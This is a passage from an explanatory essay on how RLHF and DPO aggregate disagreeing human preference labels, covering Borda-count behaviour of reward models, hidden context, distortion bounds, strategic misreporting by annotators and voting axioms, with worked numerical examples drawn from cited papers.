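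Using one label also makes sense when annotators have the role Coyne calls extension. If the developer's policy is tact, it is correct to give less weight to the two annotators who prefer bluntness. Measuring annotators' reliability against examples labelled by the people who wrote the policy would be safer than measuring it against the majority, which can also misunderstand the policy.

Dawid-Skene runs the same way whether the two annotators are breaking a rule or expressing a legitimate view, so the developer has to decide which it is before choosing a method. That decision may differ between criteria. In the example with ten annotators, the two who prefer bluntness are as accurate as everyone else on the 60 pairs where the standards agree, but a single reliability score cuts their weight there too. If those 60 pairs are about drug doses and the other 40 are about tone, the method gives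 less weight to two accurate annotators on drug doses because they prefer a blunter tone. Estimating reliability separately for facts would restore each one's full weight of 2.20 on those pairs.

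## What a single anonymous comparison cannot show

Much of the information about annotators' preferences is lost before anyone combines their labels. When an unnamed annotator picks answer A over answer B, the developer learns only which one she preferred, not how much she preferred it, why, whether B would also have been acceptable, or whether she wanted something that neither answer offered. Some of these gaps remain even if thousands of other unnamed people add one label each.

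### How strongly, and why

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and would rather read about something else. Training on the users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly better for the majority but may leave poorer students unaware of how they could afford college.

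Suppose that 80% of users are richer, and that the information makes each of them 1 point worse off but each poorer student 10 points better off. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 points per user, yet 80% of comparisons go against including the information.

Some developers ask annotators how strong each preference is. They can then require a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the preference is strong, as Meta did for Llama 2, or give that label more weight. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a follow-up to HelpSteer2 that studied both methods. *ResponseRank* (2025) instead ranks comparisons by strength to get better estimates from limited data.

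But one annotator's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and if the grades are noisy enough, a developer may do better without them. In simulations for *When Less Is More* (2025), plain choices recovered the true order of a set of items faster than graded ones did, and their advantage grew as the grades became noisier. The simulations assumed one true order, so they are a good reason to drop noisy grades when everyone shares a standard, but they don't help with the Pell Grant, where people stand to gain or lose very different amounts.

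The comparison also leaves out the reason for the choice, unless the developer asks for it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a public dataset in which annotators explained 44% of their choices. One annotator preferred an answer for its "measured advice and recognizing each child develops at their own pace". Explanations like this can reveal what an annotator noticed, but they are less reliable evidence of what caused the choice, since most people in Wu's experiment readily explained choices they hadn't made.

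### When both answers would do

A forced choice turns two acceptable answers into a winner and a loser. *Hidden Consensus* illustrates this with the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, so either date can be right depending on what the person is asking about.

In the study, 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Three language models answered every prompt, and three participants judged each prompt's answers. They marked each answer as acceptable or not instead of picking a winner, so they could accept all three or none.

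Participants accepted more than one answer in 225 of the 321 sets of judgements (70%). These judgements imply that, if shown the same answers in pairs, participants would have accepted both in 41% of pairs, only one in 48% and neither in 11%. Someone who accepts both answers may still prefer one, so the 41% may not all be ties. But a dataset of forced choices would record all three kinds of pair in the same way.

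The paper's headline finding is that for 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), a majority of the three participants accepted at least two answers. A rule that keeps only the most widely accepted answer would discard the others. The paper calls this "hidden consensus", which is too strong. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The 79% therefore reflects how readily participants accepted answers and is little evidence that they agreed on which ones. The instructions may have encouraged them to accept more by telling them that there was no single correct answer.

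Participants' written reasons are better evidence that they accepted answers on purpose. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer with practical advice. Two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations, saying it offered realistic options.

Developers could keep some of this information by letting annotators declare ties. OpenAI discarded ties when it trained InstructGPT's reward model. Ordinary DPO does worse when its training data treats ties as clear preferences. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced DPO's Bradley-Terry formula with two older formulas that give ties their own probability. Adding ties then no longer made performance worse in their translation and summarisation experiments.

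Even a tie doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are bad. Bradley-Terry scores don't either, because the model uses only the difference between them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes a consequence for fairness. A person's comparisons determine her scores only up to a constant, so a developer can't use them to tell who is worst off under a given answer. A rule such as "choose the answer that is best for whoever likes it least" therefore has no definite result. Averaging people's scores still works, because adding a constant to one person's scores changes every answer's average by the same amount.

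### Answers that nobody offered

A choice between two answers can't reveal a preference for a third. Zhang and colleagues imagine two groups of users who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. One group wants a reply that affirms their faith, and the other wants a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, annotators from the first group have to choose between two replies they don't want, and no number of these choices will show that they wanted one that affirms their faith.

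To find out how common this is, the researchers compared people's preferences with the answers models write. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for writing help or travel tips, and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers prepared three of the answers to express different values, and the fourth was a Llama model's default reply.

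Most prompts tested one of two contrasts from international surveys of values: secular and rational values versus traditional and religious ones, or self-expression versus survival, meaning an emphasis on economic and physical security. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and GPT-4o classified the results.

People's average choices clustered near the middle of both contrasts, with many people on every side. The models' English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of people scored within the models' range. The answers leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

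This comparison probably overstates how much people differ. They chose from answers that the researchers had deliberately made very different, and each person's score is based on roughly seven choices per contrast. If people clicked at random, their scores would also center near the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model's score averages over more prompts, so chance affects it less.

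The evidence about what models offer doesn't have this problem. Annotators usually see at most four answers to a prompt. When a model wrote four answers to one prompt, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one favoured survival values 30% of the time. Asking for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. The models could write such answers but rarely did by default.

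The missing answers also limited what models could learn. Zhang and colleagues took prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o play an annotator who always tried to pick the answer closer to a given value. They then trained Llama models on its choices. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, the trained models expressed the value better than the untrained ones only about half the time, so they had learned almost nothing. With more varied answers from one model, they did so about 70 to 90% of the time. GPT-4o also judged the results. Real annotators would be less single-minded, so their preferences should be even harder to learn from the original answers.

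Community Alignment therefore uses answers that a model wrote to be different. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, two thirds of them in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts. The paper describes this overlap as a first for a preference dataset, although MultiPref already had four annotators for every pair.

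### Two crowds with the same labels

More information is lost when each comparison comes from a different unnamed person. Suppose two crowds judge the same pair of answers. In the first, everyone is undecided and picks A 60% of the time. In the second, 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B. If each person gives one label, both crowds choose A 60% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry model scores A 0.41 higher than B in both cases.

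Yet a developer should probably treat the two crowds differently. In the first, A suits everyone slightly better. In the second, training the model towards A gives two people in five an answer they always reject.

Asking each person to label the pair twice would distinguish the two crowds. If everyone chooses the first answer with 60% probability each time, a person repeats her choice with a probability of 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. If 60% of people always choose the first answer and the rest always choose the second, everyone repeats their choice. Having a thousand people label the pair once each would only measure the 60% more precisely.

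In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove a general version of this. They describe people's views on a pair of answers with three numbers: the average lean towards one answer, how much that lean varies from person to person, and how often people have no preference. Single anonymous choices determine the first number but allow a wide range of values for the other two. With a 60–40 split, people could have no preference anywhere from 0 to 80% of the time. The table adds two more crowds that produce the same split.

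| Crowd | Labels for A | People who repeat their choice | People who would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 60% | 52% | 0% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% always pick A, 80% have no preference and toss a coin | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Half pick A 80% of the time, half pick it 40% of the time | 60% | 60% | 0% |

A developer can tell the last two crowds apart by giving annotators an option to decline, but not by collecting repeated labels. The option doesn't help with the other three crowds, because nobody in them would use it. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer needs both repeated labels and the option to decline to determine all three numbers.

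Lasting disagreement is the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which one person's two labels for the same comparison disagree. In all four crowds, two different people disagree 48% of the time. In the first, one person's two labels also disagree 48% of the time, so none of the disagreement is lasting. In the second, nobody contradicts herself, so all 48 points come from stable differences between people. In the other two, lasting disagreement accounts for 8 points.

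These results assume that someone with no preference picks at random when forced to choose, and that her second label doesn't depend on her first. If she remembers her first choice and sticks to it, an arbitrary choice will look like a stable preference. Stable disagreement can also arise without a difference in values, for example when one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "kind".

Measuring all this for every pair would be very expensive. Suppose a developer wants to know whether disagreement about one pair is mostly noise, mostly lasting or mostly a lack of preference. If the true values are 0.2 away from the cut-offs, the paper's formulas guarantee 95% confidence, even in the worst case, with about 15,300 people labelling once, 3,800 labelling twice and 240 with the option to decline. In the researchers' simulations, 512 single labels and at most 64 of each of the other kinds were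 enough. The researchers envisage collecting repeated labels on a small part of a dataset and using ordinary comparisons for the rest.

### Why comparisons cannot recover average benefit

Now suppose the Pell Grant information gives each poorer student 2 points instead of 10. The average benefit becomes 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1, or −0.4, so a developer who wants the highest average should leave the information out. But the comparisons are the same as before, with 80% against it. Any method that uses only the comparisons has to rank the two answers the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

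Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this point in general (Theorem 3.4). In their setup, a learning method gets unlimited comparisons of every pair of answers, each from a random person whose circumstances it can't observe. Each person picks the answer that benefits her more, or tosses a coin if the two are equal. For any fixed procedure that turns these choices into scores, there is some population for which the scores don't rank the answers by average benefit. Standard reward models instead rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count.

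Recording who gave each label wouldn't be enough. A developer who knew every student's income would learn that the poorer ones want the information, but not how much they gain from it, because each makes the same choice whether she gains 2 points or 10. The developer would need a measure of how strong each preference is, such as ratings on a scale that everyone uses in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard statistical method recovers the average from such ratings.

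Whether this is a serious failure depends on whether average benefit is the right goal. Maximizing average benefit requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss, and it gives the most influence to people with extreme preferences. The researchers warn that this could be quite dangerous. The comparisons are enough for a developer who thinks the majority should decide, because they correctly show that 80% don't want the information.

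### What linked labels restore

Shirali and colleagues make a more favourable assumption. They divide people into types with different scores, and suppose that each person chooses according to a smooth formula such as Bradley-Terry. Strong preferences now leave a trace, because people who hold them choose more consistently. But when the labels are anonymous, a developer can't tell a few strong preferences from many weak ones:

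| Population | Average lead of A | Labels for A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives A a lead of 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 10% give A a lead of 10, the rest are indifferent | 1 | 55% |
| 1% give A a lead of 100, the rest are indifferent | 1 | 50.5% |

Making the committed group smaller and its preference stronger can bring the labels arbitrarily close to a coin toss without changing the average. The same is true if the group prefers B. A method that always found the right order would therefore have to find it from labels that are practically coin tosses. Shirali and colleagues prove that with at least two answers and two types of people, no method can learn the ranking by average score from anonymous comparisons. They also prove that most practical training methods can't use such data to estimate how much people's preferences vary.

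Partial recovery takes very little extra information. The developer needs some comparisons in pairs that come from the same person, even if they concern different prompts. A model can learn from these how one choice predicts another, and so estimate V, the variance in how far people put A ahead. If Δ is A's average lead and σ is the Bradley-Terry curve, then:

P(A preferred to B) ≈ σ(Δ) + ½ σ″(Δ) V

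The term σ″ measures how the curve bends. It is negative when A is ahead, so disagreement pulls the result towards 50%. With an average lead of 1 and a variance of 1, A wins about 69% of comparisons instead of 73%. A developer who ignored the variance would infer a lead of only 0.78 from that 69%.

The correction works when people's preferences are fairly close to the average. In the table's second population, the variance is 9, and the formula predicts that A wins 32% of comparisons, but A actually wins 55%. The correction is therefore least reliable for a small group with a very strong preference, like the students who need the Pell Grant.

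To recover the average lead exactly, the developer has to know all the types and get a label from each of them on every pair. Suppose there are two equally common types, one that puts A ahead by 2 and one that puts B ahead by 1, so A's average lead is 0.5. Both types pick A 23.7% of the time, and both pick B 8.7% of the time. A wins 73% of the cases where they agree, which corresponds to a lead of 1. Dividing that lead by two, the number of types, gives the correct average of 0.5.

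This method ignores every case in which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method of this general kind that trains the language model directly, as DPO does, must also ignore those cases to reach the right average. With many types, unanimous cases would be rare, so most labels would go unused. A developer can avoid this by training a separate reward model for each type, but that takes more computing and storage.

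### Why three answers can do what two cannot

Suppose half of people want longer answers and half want shorter ones, equally strongly. Every comparison between a shorter and a longer answer then splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody cared about length. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) use this kind of symmetry in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* to prove that one comparison per person isn't enough to determine how preferences are distributed, even with infinitely many people. Showing each annotator more answers is another way to recover some of the missing information.

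Choosing the best of three answers breaks the symmetry. In the table, each step up in length adds 2 to the score for people who like long answers and subtracts 2 for people who like short ones.

| Population | Pick the short answer | Pick the medium answer | Pick the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares about length | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half want long answers, half want short ones | 44% | 12% | 44% |

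Both groups tend to avoid the medium answer, so its low share shows that people have opposing preferences. Stronger preferences would lower its share further.

The general result applies when a person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, such as length and formality, and the weights differ from person to person. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a 2012 theorem from economics showing that, under mild conditions, one anonymous choice among three answers per person is enough to learn how the weights vary, provided there are enough people and the answers vary enough. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for the probit model, a different formula for choices, finding that best-of-three choices are sufficient and pairs are not.

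Some projects already collect this information. Annotators for Community Alignment choose one answer out of four. InstructGPT's annotators ranked several answers at once, though OpenAI then split the rankings into pairs. A developer who pools such pairs without recording which came from the same ranking loses the information the third answer added.

The theorem is less helpful if the developer doesn't know which features matter. It also requires varied answers. If all three replies to a grieving user were secular, the developer would learn little about who wanted a religious one.

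Anonymous comparisons can be enough to recover annotators' separate preferences if the developer already knows a great deal about the annotators. In a toy experiment, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) used a model built on the correct assumption that the data came from two people who chose in a particular way. The model recovered both people's preferences from labels that didn't show who had given them. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, which concern what a method can guarantee for every possible population. In practice, developers rarely know how many kinds of annotator they have.

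### When the loss does no harm

Anonymous comparisons are good enough when people share a standard and differ only through random mistakes, and they can be good enough even when people's preferences differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons rank answers by average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer. That distribution must also be reasonably ordinary, as common ones such as the bell curve are.

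Passing moods and lapses of attention might meet this condition. Pell Grant information doesn't, because its value varies between students far more than the value of most other advice does. A taste for long answers doesn't either, since someone who likes one long answer more than most people do will probably like other long answers more too.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that a different training rule can also recover the order of average benefit, under assumptions they call mild. They keep the ordinary comparisons but train the reward model to predict which answer wins instead of how often it wins. In simulations with artificial personas, this reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. Their assumptions must rule out some populations like the students in the Pell Grant example, where the majority prefers the answer with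 the lower average benefit.

A developer can't check such assumptions using anonymous comparisons alone, because the comparisons look the same whether poorer students gain 2 points or 10. The developer also needs some of the information that a single label leaves out, such as a rating of how much the answer matters to the person who chose it.

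## How a reward model weighs pooled comparisons

Developers train reward models on anonymous comparisons, and the model gives every answer a score even when the annotators wanted different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that, in an idealised setting, these scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that rewards an answer for beating the others often, no matter by how much. Developers don't need to choose this rule, because it follows from fitting the Bradley-Terry model to pooled choices.

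### From hidden context to a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues write an answer's value as u(a, z). The a stands for what the reward model can see, which is the prompt and the answer, and z is the hidden context. The annotator's identity belongs to z, and so do the instructions she was following, the user she pictured and a momentary lapse of attention. If each annotator picks the answer that is worth more to her, then:

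P(A preferred to B) = share of contexts z in which u(A, z) > u(B, z)

An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins against each answer it could face, averaged over those answers. A tie counts as half a win. The name comes from an election method in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate earns a point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

Their Theorem 3.1 assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often, that labels are unlimited and that the reward model can give any answer any score. Answer A then scores higher than answer B exactly when A has the higher Borda count. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove a slightly stronger version, which suggests a simple way to see why:

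1. Training raises an answer's score if the answer wins more often than its score predicts, and lowers it if the answer wins less often.
2. Training settles when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one.
3. If A ends up with a higher score than B, the formula predicts that A does better than B against every rival. A's predicted average is therefore higher.
4. The predicted and actual averages are equal, so A's actual average is higher too.

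Developers often add a penalty on large scores. This shifts the match in step 2 a little but doesn't change the order.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers. A is worth 10 points to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. B is worth 3 points to 90% of people and 1 point to the rest, and C is worth 2 points to everyone. The last column gives the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores, with C set to 0.

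| Answer | Average value | Wins against the other two | Average win rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 1.03 |
| B | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 65% | 1.17 |
| C | 2.0 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% | 0 |

A has the highest average value, and most people prefer it to either alternative. B still gets the top score because it beats C so decisively. The fitted scores predict that A beats B 46% of the time, but the actual rate is 60%. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce all three pairwise percentages, so the fit matches each answer's average win rate but mispredicts every pair.

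Real datasets are less complete than the theorem assumes. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, often only once per pair, and the reward model has to estimate the remaining preferences from similar answers. Pooling therefore tends towards the Borda count, but an actual reward model can depart from it.

### Why high stakes count for little

In the Pell Grant example, each poorer student gains 10 points (an invented figure) from the information. Including it helps students on average, but the answer that includes it loses 80% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model scores the answer without it 1.39 higher.

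Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this by looking at one person at a time. Her contribution to an answer's Borda count is the share of the other answers that she ranks below it. Suppose her values for different answers follow a bell curve. An answer one standard deviation above her average beats 84% of the others, and one three standard deviations above it beats 99.9%. No answer can beat more than 100%, so a poorer student's vote counts about the same whether the grant information is very useful to her or decides whether she goes to college. Near the middle of the curve, where many answers are almost equally good, a small dislike can move an answer below many others.

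Siththaranjan and colleagues see a danger in catering to extreme preferences. This limit also guards against that danger, because a small group can't win under the Borda count just by having stronger preferences.

The Borda count also explains why, in their Theorem 3.2, pooled comparisons rank answers by average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Of any two answers, the one with the higher average is then at least as likely to beat any third answer and more likely to win when the two are compared, so it has the higher Borda count. Similarly, if annotators carelessly record the wrong choice on a random 10% of comparisons, the gaps between win rates shrink but the order stays the same. For example, win rates of 65%, 60% and 25% become 62%, 58% and 30%.

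### How the other answers change the ranking

An answer's average win rate depends on its opponents. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the Borda count with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first although three of the five people prefer blue.

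Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two, even though nobody's opinion of red or blue would have changed. Including green helps red because all five people put red above green, while two of them put blue below green.

In feedback work, these opponents are whatever answers a model happened to write. Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO follows the Borda count too, and show how sensitive the result can be. In one of their examples, two equally common groups give three answers these values:

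| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

DPO ranks answer 2 above answer 1 when answer 3 makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but reverses that order at 4%. More data wouldn't help, because the result already assumes unlimited comparisons. The example is sensitive to small changes, though, because answers 1 and 2 split their direct comparisons almost evenly.

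The researchers found a similar effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car. The researchers estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each response. The Borda count put "not too likely" first, although each group ranked it second or third. Shifting a fifth of the sampling weight among the alternatives changed the winner. They picked this question as an illustration but report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

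Near-duplicate answers can change which values a reward model scores highest. Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three kinds of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original set gave romance the highest average score. When the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, art scored highest. Giving less weight to answers that resemble many others kept the scores roughly stable. The experiment used simulated annotators and only one prompt, and the researchers draw no conclusion about how often duplicates cause problems in practice.

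An annotator sees only the two answers she is comparing. She can't control how much her choice affects the ranking, because that depends on a pool of answers she never sees.

### When it pays to misreport

Under the Borda count, a voter can help her favourite by ranking its main rival last. In the colour example, suppose two of the three people who like blue best claim to prefer green to red. Red's total falls from 7 to 5, green's rises to 4, and blue wins with 6. An annotator would do the same by picking green over red whenever the two came up.

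Another voting rule would not remove the problem. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that every reasonable rule for choosing among several options sometimes rewards dishonest votes. Collecting ratings and using the median partly avoids this. If three annotators rate an answer 20, 50 and 70, the median is 50. If the third annotator exaggerates and enters 100, the median stays at 50, while the average rises from 47 to 57.

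*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that estimate each annotator's preferences separately before combining them. With one such method, a single dishonest annotator could make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case by claiming a strong interest in a feature that nobody cares about. But a method that always makes honesty the best strategy for each of k annotators can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or 2.5% with 40 annotators. Under further assumptions, a method based on medians nearly removes the incentive to lie and approaches the best result as annotators and data are added.

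These are worst cases, and they concern methods that keep track of who gave each label. In ordinary pooled training, an annotator would need to know the rule, the other annotators' tastes and the competing answers to manipulate the result. Someone who knows the project only by a code name knows none of these, so dividing the work gives a developer some protection. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* agrees that ignorance can weaken the incentive to manipulate, but warns that developers often can't guarantee it. For example, a group organised to influence a chatbot through public feedback buttons could learn a lot by experimenting.

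### Pooling two sets of instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained reward models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels, and both together. In the pooled data, the hidden context was whether the annotator had been judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

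The reward models were tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe answer and one harmful one. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of cases, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the one trained on the pooled comparisons in 25.1%. On ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model picked the more helpful answer 49.5% of the time, about the same as chance, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model and 68.2% for the pooled model.

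An appendix describes an important limit. The reward models the researchers first trained, on the original labels, could use the prompt to predict which question the annotators had answered, because most prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, while most in the helpfulness data were innocent requests. To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data with the opposite objective.

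The 25.1% therefore comes from a dataset altered to make the conflict harder to resolve. It is good evidence that pooling conflicting labels can weaken a safety standard, but it doesn't measure how much Anthropic's original pooling did so. The first attempt suggests that pooling does less damage when the prompt reveals the missing context. A prompt is much more likely to reveal that a user is trying to cause trouble than that the annotator values bluntness.

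### Giving each answer a range of scores

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model produces an average μ and a spread σ for each answer, and predicts choices with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If A's average is 1 point higher, A should win 84% of the time when the combined spread in the denominator is 1, but only 60% of the time when it is 4. An answer that sometimes beats much stronger ones and sometimes loses to much weaker ones gets a large spread. The second version gives each answer a probability for each of ten score levels, so it can also represent annotators split into two camps.

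A developer can then rank answers cautiously, by the low end of their range of scores. Suppose a harmful answer has an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and a safe answer has an average of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The harmful answer ranks higher by average, but its 1st-percentile score is −1.33, compared with 0.03 for the safe one. The table shows the results of this ranking on the pooled data.

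| Reward model | Ranking by | Harmful answer scored higher | More helpful answer picked on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | Average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread | Lowest 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels | Average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels | Lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When the new models ranked answers by average value, they did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary model. All of the improvement came from caution about answers with a wide range of values. Caution works here because the two sets of labels disagree about answers that are both helpful and harmful. It would be a poor policy for the Pell Grant, where the answer with the widest range of values is the one that some students need most.

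In both versions, the visible text explained less of the variation in scores when the labels were pooled. For the first version, the share fell from 89% on helpfulness labels and 77% on harmlessness labels to 53% on the pooled data. For the second, it fell from 63% and 53% to 41%. A single share is hard to interpret, because 53% came from pooled labels in the first version and from harmlessness labels alone in the second. A developer who has only pooled data has no baseline for comparison.

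These experiments used Llama 2, a long-outdated model, and later results have been mixed. Zhang and colleagues tested the version with an average and a spread on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets that keep each annotator's label. It predicted individual preferences 53% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, compared with 65% and 68% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same labels. They then revised the method to learn from ties and the strength of each preference, and to account for annotators' tendency to give similar answers similar scores. These changes raised accuracy to 66% and 68%, and the revised model was also better at identifying the pairs that annotators disagreed on.

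A bell curve has only one peak, so it fits badly when people form two camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a newer kind of reward model whose score distributions can have several peaks, and finds that multiple peaks are more common where annotators disagree more. A wide or multi-peaked distribution still can't show why people differed. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk about the 2023 paper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell said the method's main use is detecting hidden context, and advised developers to look more closely at their data when they find it.

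### How much average benefit pooling can lose

The Pell Grant example shows that pooling can pick an answer that is worse on average, but not how much worse. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated limits on this loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to her own Bradley-Terry formula. A method's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method delivers. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the best average value, and a distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half of it.

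The lowest distortion a method can guarantee depends on how reliably people choose. Suppose a person picks an answer worth 1 to them over an answer worth 0 in 99% of cases. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.34, even with unlimited data. This means no method can guarantee more than about 43% of the highest possible average value.

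A small group with high stakes is enough to produce this loss. Suppose 1% of users value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the remaining 99% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.0043. The small group picks A 99% of the time, and everyone else picks it just under half the time, so A wins 50% of its comparisons, as does every other answer. The comparisons therefore don't distinguish A from the others, although its average value is 2.34 times as high as theirs.

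The Borda count can do worse than this limit. On the same assumption about reliability, its distortion is at most 2.34 squared, or about 5.5, so it always achieves at least 18% of the best average.

That guarantee disappears once the developer penalises the language model for drifting from its starting point, as is normal in RLHF. Suppose almost all comparisons involve answer C, which the starting model hardly ever writes. The scores of A and B then depend mainly on how often people preferred each to C. A tiny group that strongly prefers B can lift B's score above A's, even if A is far better on average. The penalty keeps the model from switching to C, so in practice it chooses between A and B, and training pushes it towards B. In examples like this, the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially as people's choices become more reliable. If the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently,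 the distortion has no upper limit.

The example requires a large mismatch between the answers annotators compare and the answers the model tends to write. Developers can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of the current model's own answers, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss could be when the two match. Nash learning, an alternative that trains a model to win at least half of its comparisons against any permitted rival, keeps the 2.34 guarantee with or without a mismatch. All of these figures are worst cases, not estimates of how much benefit an actual chatbot has lost.

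### When a reward model overrules everyone

Voting theorists also judge rules by axioms, basic requirements that any fair rule should meet. One of the weakest is Pareto optimality, which requires A to rank above B if everyone prefers A. The Borda count satisfies it, but *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that reward models can violate it when they score an answer by a weighted sum of its features.

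The proof uses two features, which could be detail and warmth. One group of annotators likes both equally, while a smaller group dislikes detail and doesn't care about warmth. Both groups compare three answers with detail of 0, 1 and 2 and warmth of 0, 1 and 1. In every pair, the larger group prefers the more detailed answer and the smaller group prefers the less detailed one. Evenly spaced scores fit these choices best, and only a reward for detail alone produces even spacing, so the fitted model gives warmth no weight.

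The researchers then add a near-copy of each answer, which hardly changes the fit. Suppose one copy loses a little detail and gains twice as much warmth. The larger group prefers the copy because the added warmth outweighs the lost detail, and the smaller group prefers it because it has less detail. The reward model still scores the copy lower than the original.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that this can also happen with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks. When annotators disagree, large score differences increase the loss. This roughly limits how much the model's scores can differ overall, and common or large differences between answers use up most of that limit. The paper also proves that weighted sums satisfy Pareto optimality in an idealised dataset where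 the differences between answers are equally large and spread evenly in all directions. This suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing more carefully which answers to compare.

It is hard to say how often reward models in practice give a lower score to an answer that every annotator prefers. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a training method with fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry model on both real and artificial data. But Hollender and Kraiczy note that unanimity becomes less likely as the number of annotators grows. They consider the axiom more relevant when the "voters" are a few principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A violation would then mean that an answer got a lower score despite being better on every principle.

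Under Ge and colleagues' second axiom, if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the reward model should produce that ranking. Weighted sums can violate this axiom, and so can the unrestricted Borda count, as the colour example shows.

### The case for the Borda count

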